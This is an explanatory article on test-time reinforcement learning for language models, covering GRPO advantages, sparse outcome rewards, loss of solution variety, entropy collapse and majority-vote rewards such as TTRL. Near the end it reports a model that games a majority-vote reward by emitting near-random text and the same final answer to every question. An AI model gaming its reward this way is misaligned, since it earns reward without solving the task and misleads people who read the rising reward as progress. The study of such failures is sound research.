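# Why test-time adaptation of language models collapses under sparse outcome rewards, and what dense intrinsic signals do about it

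## Training a model on the problem it has been asked to solve

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A user with a hard problem can use more computation on it, for instance by sampling a hundred answers and keeping the most common one. But the weights stay the same from the first answer to the hundredth, whatever the earlier answers revealed about the problem.

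Test-time adaptation, or test-time training, removes that limit. The model attempts the problem, some procedure scores the attempts, and an optimiser changes the weights before the next round. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an older form in which the model adapts to each test input by minimising an auxiliary loss that needs no labels. Its own method instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts. According to *Agentic-TTT* (2026), which deals with when a model should train at test time, systems that train on individual problems have reached superhuman results on open questions in science and mathematics. The name "test-time training" also covers a separate line of research in which models rewrite a small set of "fast weights" as a memory for long documents.

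### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as typically zero until the response ends. A rollout is a complete response, including the reasoning and the final answer or program. An outcome reward scores only the final result.

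Much of the work in this area uses an update rule named GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the problem is a programming exercise and the model writes eight programs for it. These eight rollouts are the group. A checker runs each program against a set of tests. Two programs pass and get a reward of 1; six fail and get 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, a measure of how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

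$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. In the example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

The last step changes the weights. Tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage become less so. For each token the algorithm takes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced it, and maximises the average of

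$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, once the probability of a token from a passing program has risen by a fifth, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. *DeepSeekMath* also includes a KL-divergence penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model; some later methods omit it. The updated model then writes eight new programs, and the loop repeats.

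This arithmetic gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a passing program came after a long, pointless detour in the reasoning, the tokens in that detour also get +1.73. The tokens that express a correct idea get −0.58 if the program fails because of one misplaced index.

The advantages also depend entirely on differences in reward within the group. When all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such an equal-reward group contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, if only one of the eight programs passes, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1.73 each if two pass.

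Training all the weights of a large model for one problem would take a lot of memory and compute, so test-time methods often train a LoRA adapter instead. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$, add the product of two thin matrices to get $W_0 + BA$, and train only $B$ and $A$. The inner dimension of the product is the adapter's rank. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size they cite for the language model GPT-3, full training would adjust about 151 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter has fewer than 800,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. After each problem, one can discard the adapter and start a new one for the next.

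### Where the reward comes from

The update rule works with any source of rewards, and test-time adaptation has three main ones.

The simplest reward comes from a pass/fail checker. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem in the released dataset. A program that fails one of eight tests gets the same zero as one that does not run. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this kind of reward for test-time training on single hard tasks. The checker is reliable for what its tests cover, but until the model first solves a problem, every attempt scores zero.

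Often no checker is available at test time. A competition math question, for example, has a correct answer, but the model's answers can't be compared with it because nobody has supplied it. Zuo and colleagues therefore sample many answers from the model and treat the most common one as correct. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. This majority-vote reward can be computed for any question with a short final answer, but it measures only agreement, so it rewards a wrong answer when that answer is the most common.

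The third source is a continuous score on one open problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a problem such as writing a program for a graphics processor, with the inverse of the program's running time as the reward. They aim for one record-breaking solution, regardless of the average quality of the attempts. Their system, TTT-Discover, also keeps an archive of earlier solutions, from which it picks starting points for new attempts.

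A continuous score gives the model more to learn from than pass/fail when, say, sixty programs all fall short of the record, because some are faster than others and their advantages therefore differ. Some researchers call such rewards "dense" for this reason, as *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) does in its work on code for graphics processors. But each rollout still receives only one score. One training step of TTT-Discover uses 512 rollouts, and the cost estimate that Yuksekgonul and colleagues give assumes about 16,000 generated tokens in each, so a step produces about eight million tokens and 512 scores. If one program runs twice as fast as another, the score does not show which of its 16,000 tokens made the difference. Invalid solutions also all score zero, so on a problem where valid solutions are hard to write, the continuous reward behaves much like pass/fail.

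### Dense and intrinsic are different properties

Strictly, a sparse reward arrives rarely or only at the end, so most tokens, and many whole rollouts, get no feedback of their own. A dense signal covers more of the model's output, because it is available for many tokens or steps, or for failed rollouts.

Whether a signal is intrinsic depends on its source. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses the term for rewards that the model generates by itself, without correct answers, and divides them into rewards for certainty (how confident the model is along a response) and rewards for agreement among several responses. An intrinsic signal in this sense involves no outside judgement of correctness. The two properties vary independently:

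| | Intrinsic | From outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense** | The model's confidence at each token | A compiler message that points to the faulty line |
| **Sparse** | Agreement with the majority answer | A pass/fail verdict, or one score for the finished program |

A compiler message is text, so it must be converted into numbers before an optimiser can use it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* does this by adding the message to the model's context and recomputing the probability of each token in the attempt. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the message made less likely. The conversion relies on the model's own probability estimates, but the information about what went wrong comes from the compiler, so the message belongs in the right-hand column.

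In practice, the table's categories overlap. A method can compute confidence at every token and then average it into one number per rollout, which no longer distinguishes a good step from a bad one. The average may still separate rollouts with equal outcome rewards, which is useful, but the signal is then dense only in a weaker sense.

An exploration bonus is added to the reward or the advantage to favour rare, uncertain or surprising behaviour. Most of the bonuses proposed for language models are intrinsic, but not all intrinsic rewards encourage exploration. Rewards for confidence, for example, favour what the model already finds likely.

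### How to tell whether a model has stopped exploring

The usual measure of success is pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct. The companion measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing $n$ samples, at least as many as $k$, counting the number $c$ that are correct, and averaging over problems the quantity

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

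The fraction is the chance that none of the k samples drawn from the n is correct. Two of the eight programs above are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious formula, $1-(1-0.25)^4$, which gives 0.68, is biased.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@32 of 0.5, since further samples never change the outcome. A second model that solves every problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 0.1 and a pass@32 of 0.97. The second model is far better for someone who needs a single correct solution and has a checker to recognise it.

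Test-time training can reduce the number of problems a model is able to solve, even with many attempts at each. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a test-time run on a small mathematics model with LoRA adapters and the majority-vote reward. When nothing encouraged exploration, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 samples (pass@32) fell from 0.816 to 0.561 over 200 steps.

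Entropy measures variety more directly. For a set of options with probabilities $p$ it is $-\sum p \log p$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, four equally common methods have an entropy of 2 bits, while two methods used 90% and 10% of the time have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The choice of options matters a great deal, because entropy over next tokens can stay high while the model only rewords the same argument. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about most exploration techniques, which vary the tokens without necessarily varying the strategy. Entropy over final answers or families of algorithms comes closer to measuring the variety that matters in a search, though using families requires deciding which solutions belong to the same one.

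Narrowing is the loss of this variety in answers or methods. It can happen while average accuracy rises, unlike an accuracy breakdown, in which continued training makes the model correct less often. It also differs from the problem of equal-reward groups. Eight wrong programs built on eight different ideas form an equal-reward group without any narrowing. A policy that writes the same correct program almost every time has narrowed badly, but its occasional mistakes still produce non-zero advantages.

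### The claim and its source

The claim that test-time training suffers from mode collapse (the paper's term for narrowing) under sparse outcome rewards comes from *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, which proposes a bonus for text on which several adapters disagree. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) make the claim in one sentence of their related-work section: "without dense intrinsic signals, adaptation converges prematurely on familiar solution paths". Both this sentence and a similar phrase in their introduction, "paucity of dense intrinsic signals", are passing mentions.

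The sentence cites a drug design study as evidence, but the study supports its first half better than its second. *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (Thomas, Bou and De Fabritiis, 2025) used models that write molecules as strings of characters and rewarded them for similarity to known drug candidates. The paper describes mode collapse as a common weakness of such models. It also reports that longer training brought diminishing returns even with exploration bonuses, which would be unexpected if a missing bonus were the only problem.

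The first half of the claim says that adaptation under a sparse outcome reward settles early on what the model already favoured, and any run that narrows is evidence for it. The second half says that the cause is the lack of a signal that is both dense and intrinsic, which a narrowing run does not establish. Establishing it would take an experiment in which adding such a signal, and changing nothing else, preserves variety. Even then, a dense external signal or a sparse intrinsic one might have worked as well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues partly blame the objective, because a policy trained to maximise expected reward can collapse onto safe, high-scoring actions and give up the risky ones that might lead to a discovery. If they are right, changing the objective might help even when the reward stays as sparse as before.

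## How a reward given only for the final answer fails

When only the final answer is rewarded, training can stall on groups of answers that all receive the same reward, or it can narrow to a single method. These failures have different causes and need separate calculations.

### Groups in which every reward is the same

Let $p$ be the chance that one rollout succeeds. If the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no success ($0.99^8 = 0.92$). Larger groups help, but slowly:

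| Chance that one rollout succeeds | No success in 8 | No success in 64 | No success in 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

The last column is for a single group containing all the rollouts of a TTT-Discover training step. If one rollout in a thousand succeeds, the whole step would still be wasted six times out of ten.

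A group whose rollouts all succeed is as uninformative as one whose rollouts all fail. All the rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$, so a model that is right 99% of the time gets 92% of its groups of eight entirely right. The chance that a group provides any learning signal is therefore $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) call this the chance that the group is active. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the danger threshold for groups of eight at a success rate of 0.083, below which more than half of the groups contain no success.

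Larger groups can help less in real runs than the formula suggests. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trained models on problems that have many valid solutions. With groups of 16 rollouts, only 16% of updates contained both right and wrong answers, and groups of 24 raised this to 18.5%. If all the problems had shared one low success rate, the share would have risen to about 23%. Presumably many problems had success rates so close to 0 or 1 that eight more rollouts made little difference. On the Python problems, the share rose from 2.0% to 2.3%.

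A failed group can still contain useful work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect rollouts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. For the 30 questions of a 2025 mathematics competition, they then cut the model's failed attempts off just before the first error and let the model continue from there 32 times. The model had failed eight of the questions in all 32 of its original attempts, but for each of these eight, at least one truncated attempt led to a correct answer.

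When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the update is zero and doesn't narrow the policy. Plyusov and colleagues suggest that very small groups preserve pass@k because this happens to them so often. But narrowing can also create equal-reward groups, since a policy that keeps giving the same answer gets the same reward each time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion* describes a cycle in which low entropy removes the differences in reward, the gradient disappears, and leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay continue to erode the model's ability. The Python runs of d'Aliberti and colleagues fit that description. Only 1.5% of their updates carried any gradient from the task, and extending training from eight to twelve passes over the data cut pass@8 from 0.338 to 0.182.

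### Two correct methods with the same reward

Narrowing occurs only when attempts in the same group receive different rewards. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in 30% of its attempts, solves it with similar triangles in 3%, and fails in the other 67%. Both methods earn a reward of 1.

Treat each method as one option in a softmax policy. Every option $i$ has an adjustable number $z_i$, its logit, and its probability $p_i$ is $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all options. The expected reward $J$ is 0.33, so both methods have the same advantage, 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 (leaving out the division by the standard deviation). The ordinary policy gradient changes the logits in the direction that raises $J$ most steeply, which *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) works out as

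$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The logit for coordinates rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.201, and the logit for triangles at 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.0201. The rewards and advantages are equal, but coordinates get ten times the push because the policy uses them ten times as often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write the consequence as a law for the ratio of any two options, where $a_i$ is the advantage of option $i$:

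$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The gap feeds on itself, because a larger share brings a larger push.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures* uses a change of variables to show how far apart two equally rewarded options can move. If option $i$ has weight $e^{z_i}$, training lowers the reciprocal $e^{-z_i}$ by the same amount for every option with the same reward. The reciprocals start at 1/0.30 = 3.3 for coordinates and 1/0.03 = 33.3 for triangles, so their difference stays at 30. As the reciprocal for coordinates approaches zero, the weight of coordinates grows without limit, while the weight of triangles can never exceed 1/30 (about 0.033), which is only slightly above its starting value of 0.03. If all the failed attempts give the same wrong answer, coordinates are about 128 times as common as triangles by the time the policy is 99% accurate. The ratio is larger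 when the wrong answers are more varied.

Accuracy improves throughout, which does not in itself reduce the variety of methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures variety among the successful answers only. It takes the entropy of their methods, in natural logarithms, and raises $e$ to that power to get an effective number of methods. Shifting probability from failures to successes doesn't change this number as long as the mix of methods among the successes stays the same. In the example, it falls from 1.36 to 1.05.

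The natural gradient follows the same objective with a different ruler. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, whereas the ordinary gradient measures how much the logits change. The result is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Now both methods grow by the same proportion, and coordinates stay exactly ten times as common as triangles. At full accuracy the split is 91% to 9%. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use this geometry and conclude that GRPO, without sampling noise, preserves the relative frequencies of correct solutions. (*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* analyses both kinds of gradient for the majority-vote reward.)

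A real language model follows neither equation exactly. Its methods share billions of weights, so training the coordinates method may also help or harm the triangles method, and clipping and the optimiser change the updates further. d'Aliberti and colleagues leave out all of these effects and call their version of the model an abstraction. But the comparison still shows that the tenfold bias comes from how the update acts on the logits, since the reward and the objective are identical in both cases.

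### What finite groups add

Both equations assume that the policy averages over infinitely many rollouts. In a group of eight, triangles turn up 0.24 times on average, and 78% of groups contain no example at all ($0.97^8 = 0.78$). Most of those groups still produce an update, because coordinates succeed in some rollouts and others fail. Plyusov and colleagues give the probability of an active group that misses the rare method. With $p$ as the total success rate and $\tau$ as the rare method's share of all attempts, it is

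$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

For the geometry problem, this is 40% with groups of two, 74% with groups of eight, 61% with groups of 16 and 14% with groups of 64. The middle sizes are the worst because they are large enough to learn from but too small to cover everything. Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct. They also found a sign of it in a language model, where groups of eight gave better pass@1 than groups of two but worse pass@256.

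The missing examples don't bias the natural gradient on average, since triangles get more credit in the few groups where they appear. But they do add noise with lasting effects. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can vanish from a small population by chance. The fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four times as many rollouts. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach the same conclusion for GRPO. The average update neither pushes out nor protects a correct method, and drift eventually leaves only a few correct methods.

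Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with 300 responses, including two sets of correct ones that started with equal probability. The two sets' probabilities drifted apart with group sizes of 8, 16 and 32, and stayed equal only in the noise-free limit. In a larger batch of 900 runs, some of which started with unequal probabilities, one of the sets fell below one expected example per group in 92.4% of runs. Of those runs, 2.6% recovered within the next 200 updates.

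Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they attribute the separation to finite sampling alone, because the gradient also contributes. Their simulation updates logits, and an even split is unstable under the ordinary gradient, so sampling noise upsets the balance and the gradient then widens the gap. Sampling and the gradient also both contribute to the poor recovery rate. A rare method seldom appears in a group, and d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to its logit shrinks to zero along with its probability.

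### Does expected reward penalise variance?

The standard objective has no term that penalizes variance, contrary to a different explanation of narrowing by Riaz and colleagues. They write that the objective "rewards predictive reliability and penalizes variance", which would lead a policy to prefer safe changes to a solution over risky ones. But expected reward is the sum of each option's probability times its average reward, and the spread around that average doesn't affect it. If a safe edit to a program always scores 0.5 and a risky edit scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the objective ranks them equally. If the risky edit has a 51% chance of success, it ranks higher.

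A weaker complaint, that expected reward gives no extra weight to the best result, is valid when one good result is the whole aim. Suppose a third edit scores 10 one time in a hundred and 0.3 otherwise. Its average is 0.397, so the safe edit ranks higher under expected reward, although only the third edit could set a record. TTT-Discover corrects for this with an entropic objective that gives extra weight to high scores. But Riaz and colleagues used TTT-Discover as their baseline and measured its narrowing, so plain expected reward can't be the cause there.

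GRPO's normalisation causes a separate problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight rollouts score zero, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 100, so rare large rewards count for less than they would if training maximised expected reward.

Sinha and colleagues also blame the objective, and say that collapse follows under any optimisation algorithm. The natural gradient is a counterexample when outcomes are equally rewarded. It changes the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged. Their abstract describes this same behaviour. Their case is stronger when scores are continuous. If one method averages 0.80 and another 0.79, any algorithm that maximises expected reward must end up with the first, however small the difference.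 On an open problem with a continuous score, the objective therefore does favour concentration, and it selects for a high average.

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that, under pass/fail rewards, a policy that always uses one correct method and a policy that spreads itself evenly over all of them both attain the maximum reward. Triangles therefore disappear in the example because the ordinary gradient favours methods that are already common, finite groups miss rare ones, and the reward gives no extra credit for keeping a second method.

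Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. With GRPO, the policy settled on one region even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group, which cancels the outcome's probability $p_i$ in the gradient, the policy found all four. The reward was still a single number at the end of each attempt. In four dimensions, the same change brought the policy only about 30% closer to the target distribution.

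### How much variety trained models lose

Most measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on many problems whose answers a checker can grade. To tell methods apart, d'Aliberti and colleagues built problems whose checker reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is, such as which valid colouring of a graph the model produced. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ.

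When Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained with three update rules in five domains, the measure fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. Afterwards the number was as low as 22.

More sampling made little difference. In control runs, the measure of variety averaged 0.004 after training. Using 50% more rollouts raised it to 0.013 when the extra rollouts went to longer training, and to 0.008 when they went to larger groups. Replay, which stores one verified example of each method the model has found and keeps training on all of them equally, raised the measure to 0.376 and pass@8 from 0.444 to 0.748. Storing only the first success on each problem achieved more than half of the gain in variety. Replay gives no bonus for novelty or uncertainty and can't preserve a method the model never found, so its success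 suggests that much of the damage comes from the model having to rediscover methods in order to keep them.

A drop in pass@k is weaker evidence of the same loss. Plyusov and colleagues showed in a maze task that pass@k can fall even when each problem has only one solution, because training on some problems makes the model worse at others.

Test-time adaptation uses similar updates on far fewer problems, often just one, which probably makes narrowing faster. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally fell further when they trained it on smaller or more uniform sets of problems.

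### Entropy and performance

The best-known account of the trade-off between variety and accuracy dates from May 2025. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the performance $R$ of models during training to their entropy over next tokens, $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. In this fit, performance rises as entropy falls and stops at a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. The fit covered eleven open models trained without a KL penalty. According to a reader's summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

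Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Entropy drops when tokens the model already finds likely have high advantages, and rises when unlikely tokens do. In their runs the covariance stayed mostly positive. The geometry example follows the same pattern, where coordinates are the likely option that gets rewarded.

Later work confirms the fall in entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) measured the effect on entropy token by token and found that updates that lower it consistently outweigh those that raise it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

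The proposed trade-off between entropy and accuracy has not held up as a law. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. Even the original results are hard to reconcile with a fixed rate. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl, reports that one remedy by Cui and colleagues kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

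High entropy does not guarantee good results either. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often made entropy explode until the model wrote incoherent text, and that methods which held entropy at a moderate level still did worse than the paper's own method. The formula is best read as describing training without intervention. It also concerns variety in tokens rather than in ways of solving a problem.

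### Clipping, temperature and KL penalties

Clipping's upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. With the usual setting of 0.2, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%, because that is an increase of less than 20%. In Jin and colleagues' runs, raising the upper limit to 0.28 prevented the fall in entropy and even reversed it. Loosening the lower limit let unlikely tokens with negative advantages become even less likely, and entropy fell fastest of all. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) changes the limits during training to raise or lower entropy on a schedule. Clipping only has an effect once the policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts, so it does nothing on the first update from each batch. It also can't reinforce a solution method that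 no rollout used, or create an advantage in a group whose rollouts all received the same reward.

Sampling at a temperature above 1 divides the logits by that number, which flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 2, the ratio of coordinates to triangles would drop from 10 to about 3, if we treat the method as a single choice. In a language model, temperature acts on every token. Rare methods then turn up more often in the groups, but so do mistakes. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 0 to 2 with its reasoning turned off, pass@8 rose from 66% to 79%, while the accuracy of single answers fell from 62% to 56%. Raising the temperature of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from 1.0 to 1.5 cut its accuracy from 97% to 21%, as most of its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. And if training has already made coordinates 128 times as common as triangles,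 a temperature of 2 only lowers the ratio to about 11.

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the balance between equally good methods. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. Coordinates and triangles earn the same reward, so both are multiplied by the same factor and their ratio stays at 10. Training may never reach this policy, however. Li and colleagues ran 900 simulations, all with a KL penalty at strengths of 0.01 and 0.05, and nearly all of them still lost one of the correct sets. A stronger penalty would preserve the ratio better, but it would also make the model's existing mistakes harder to correct. When every response in a group gets the same reward, the penalty only pulls the model back towards its starting point.

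## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

The majority answer can be wrong, so rewarding it can help a common mistake crowd out the correct answer, through the same dynamics that let a common method crowd out a rare one. The best-known method that uses this reward is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), by Zuo and colleagues.

TTRL uses a whole test set, without its answers, as training data. For each question, the model generates 64 responses, and their most frequent final answer becomes the label. GRPO then updates the weights using 32 of the 64 responses. Training repeats each question many times and takes a new majority vote each time, so a question's label can change.

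### A right majority and a wrong one

For example, a model might generate eight responses to a question whose correct answer is 204, with five giving 204, two giving 180 and one giving 96. The majority answer is 204, so the five matching responses each get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three each get −1.29. Scoring the responses against the correct answer would produce the same advantages.

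On a second question the correct answer is 25, but the model gives 40 more often:

| Answer | Responses | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (wrong) | 3 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 25 (correct) | 2 | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| 13, 52 and 60 (wrong) | 1 each | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The vote gets the sign wrong for five of the eight responses. It still makes 13, 52 and 60 less likely, as the true label would, because any answer that differs from the label earns zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When the label is wrong, the only misjudged responses are those that gave the winning answer and those that gave the correct one, so the rewards are mostly right if the model's mistakes are spread over many different answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. The vote found the correct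 label for 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that true labels would have given.

That 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the model was right about 13% of the time before training, so a reward of zero for every response would have been about 87% accurate and taught it nothing. The penalty also lowers the correct answer most strongly when that answer is the runner-up. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the logit of 25 falls at a rate of 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094, twice as fast as the logits of 13, 52 and 60, because the model gives 25 twice as often.

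### Reported gains in accuracy

Zuo and colleagues compared each model with its own untrained version. These are their 2025 results for three of the models, as the percentage of single answers that were correct, before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (an easier competition) | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
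| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote over 64 samples. On MATH-500, its accuracy came close to that of the same model trained on the same questions with true labels.

Accuracy improved less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. The average response on the easiest level also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the gain may come from answers that now finish before the cut-off.

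Later runs mostly confirm the gains. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied TTRL to five small models on six benchmarks each and measured accuracy at the end of training instead of at the best checkpoint. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs. Three runs broke down, and four finished below the untrained model, the worst falling from 39.5% to 10.9%. All four were on multiple-choice tests, where the vote may have done more harm because wrong answers are split among only a few options.

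### How the vote and the policy reinforce each other

With enough votes, the label is the model's most common answer. If that answer has probability $p$, the expected reward is also $p$, and the answer's logit rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is positive whether the answer is right or wrong. Every other answer's logit falls, so the same answer wins the next vote by a wider margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, even if the answer is wrong. The average reward is the share of responses that agree with the majority answer, so it also climbs towards 1, and a rising reward curve is not evidence of correctness.

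When the number of responses is limited, the model's second most likely answer sometimes wins the vote. Wang and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error: the model's most likely answer may be wrong, and sampling noise may make a different answer win. Sampling more responses reduces only the noise. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the model gives the correct one 45% of the time. The correct answer wins the vote 39% of the time with 7 responses, 21% with 63 and less than 0.1% with 1,001, so a larger vote makes the wrong label more likely. The error can't be detected from the votes alone, because a decisive majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

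Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed the loop in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), during a long run on 17,398 competition problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as it did in training with true labels. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model had started writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns a perfect reward. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel, and got the full reward both times.

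Shafayat and colleagues then broke the feedback loop by computing the majority labels once, before training, and keeping them fixed. Training became much more stable, and performance stayed comparable. Many of the fixed labels were presumably wrong too, so the instability seems to come largely from labels that change as the model trains.

### Average accuracy and the survival of correct minority answers

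Average accuracy can rise while correct minority answers disappear. For example, a model might take a test of 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%. But before training, 32 attempts per question would almost certainly have included a correct answer to every question, and after training the model gets 40 questions wrong on every attempt.

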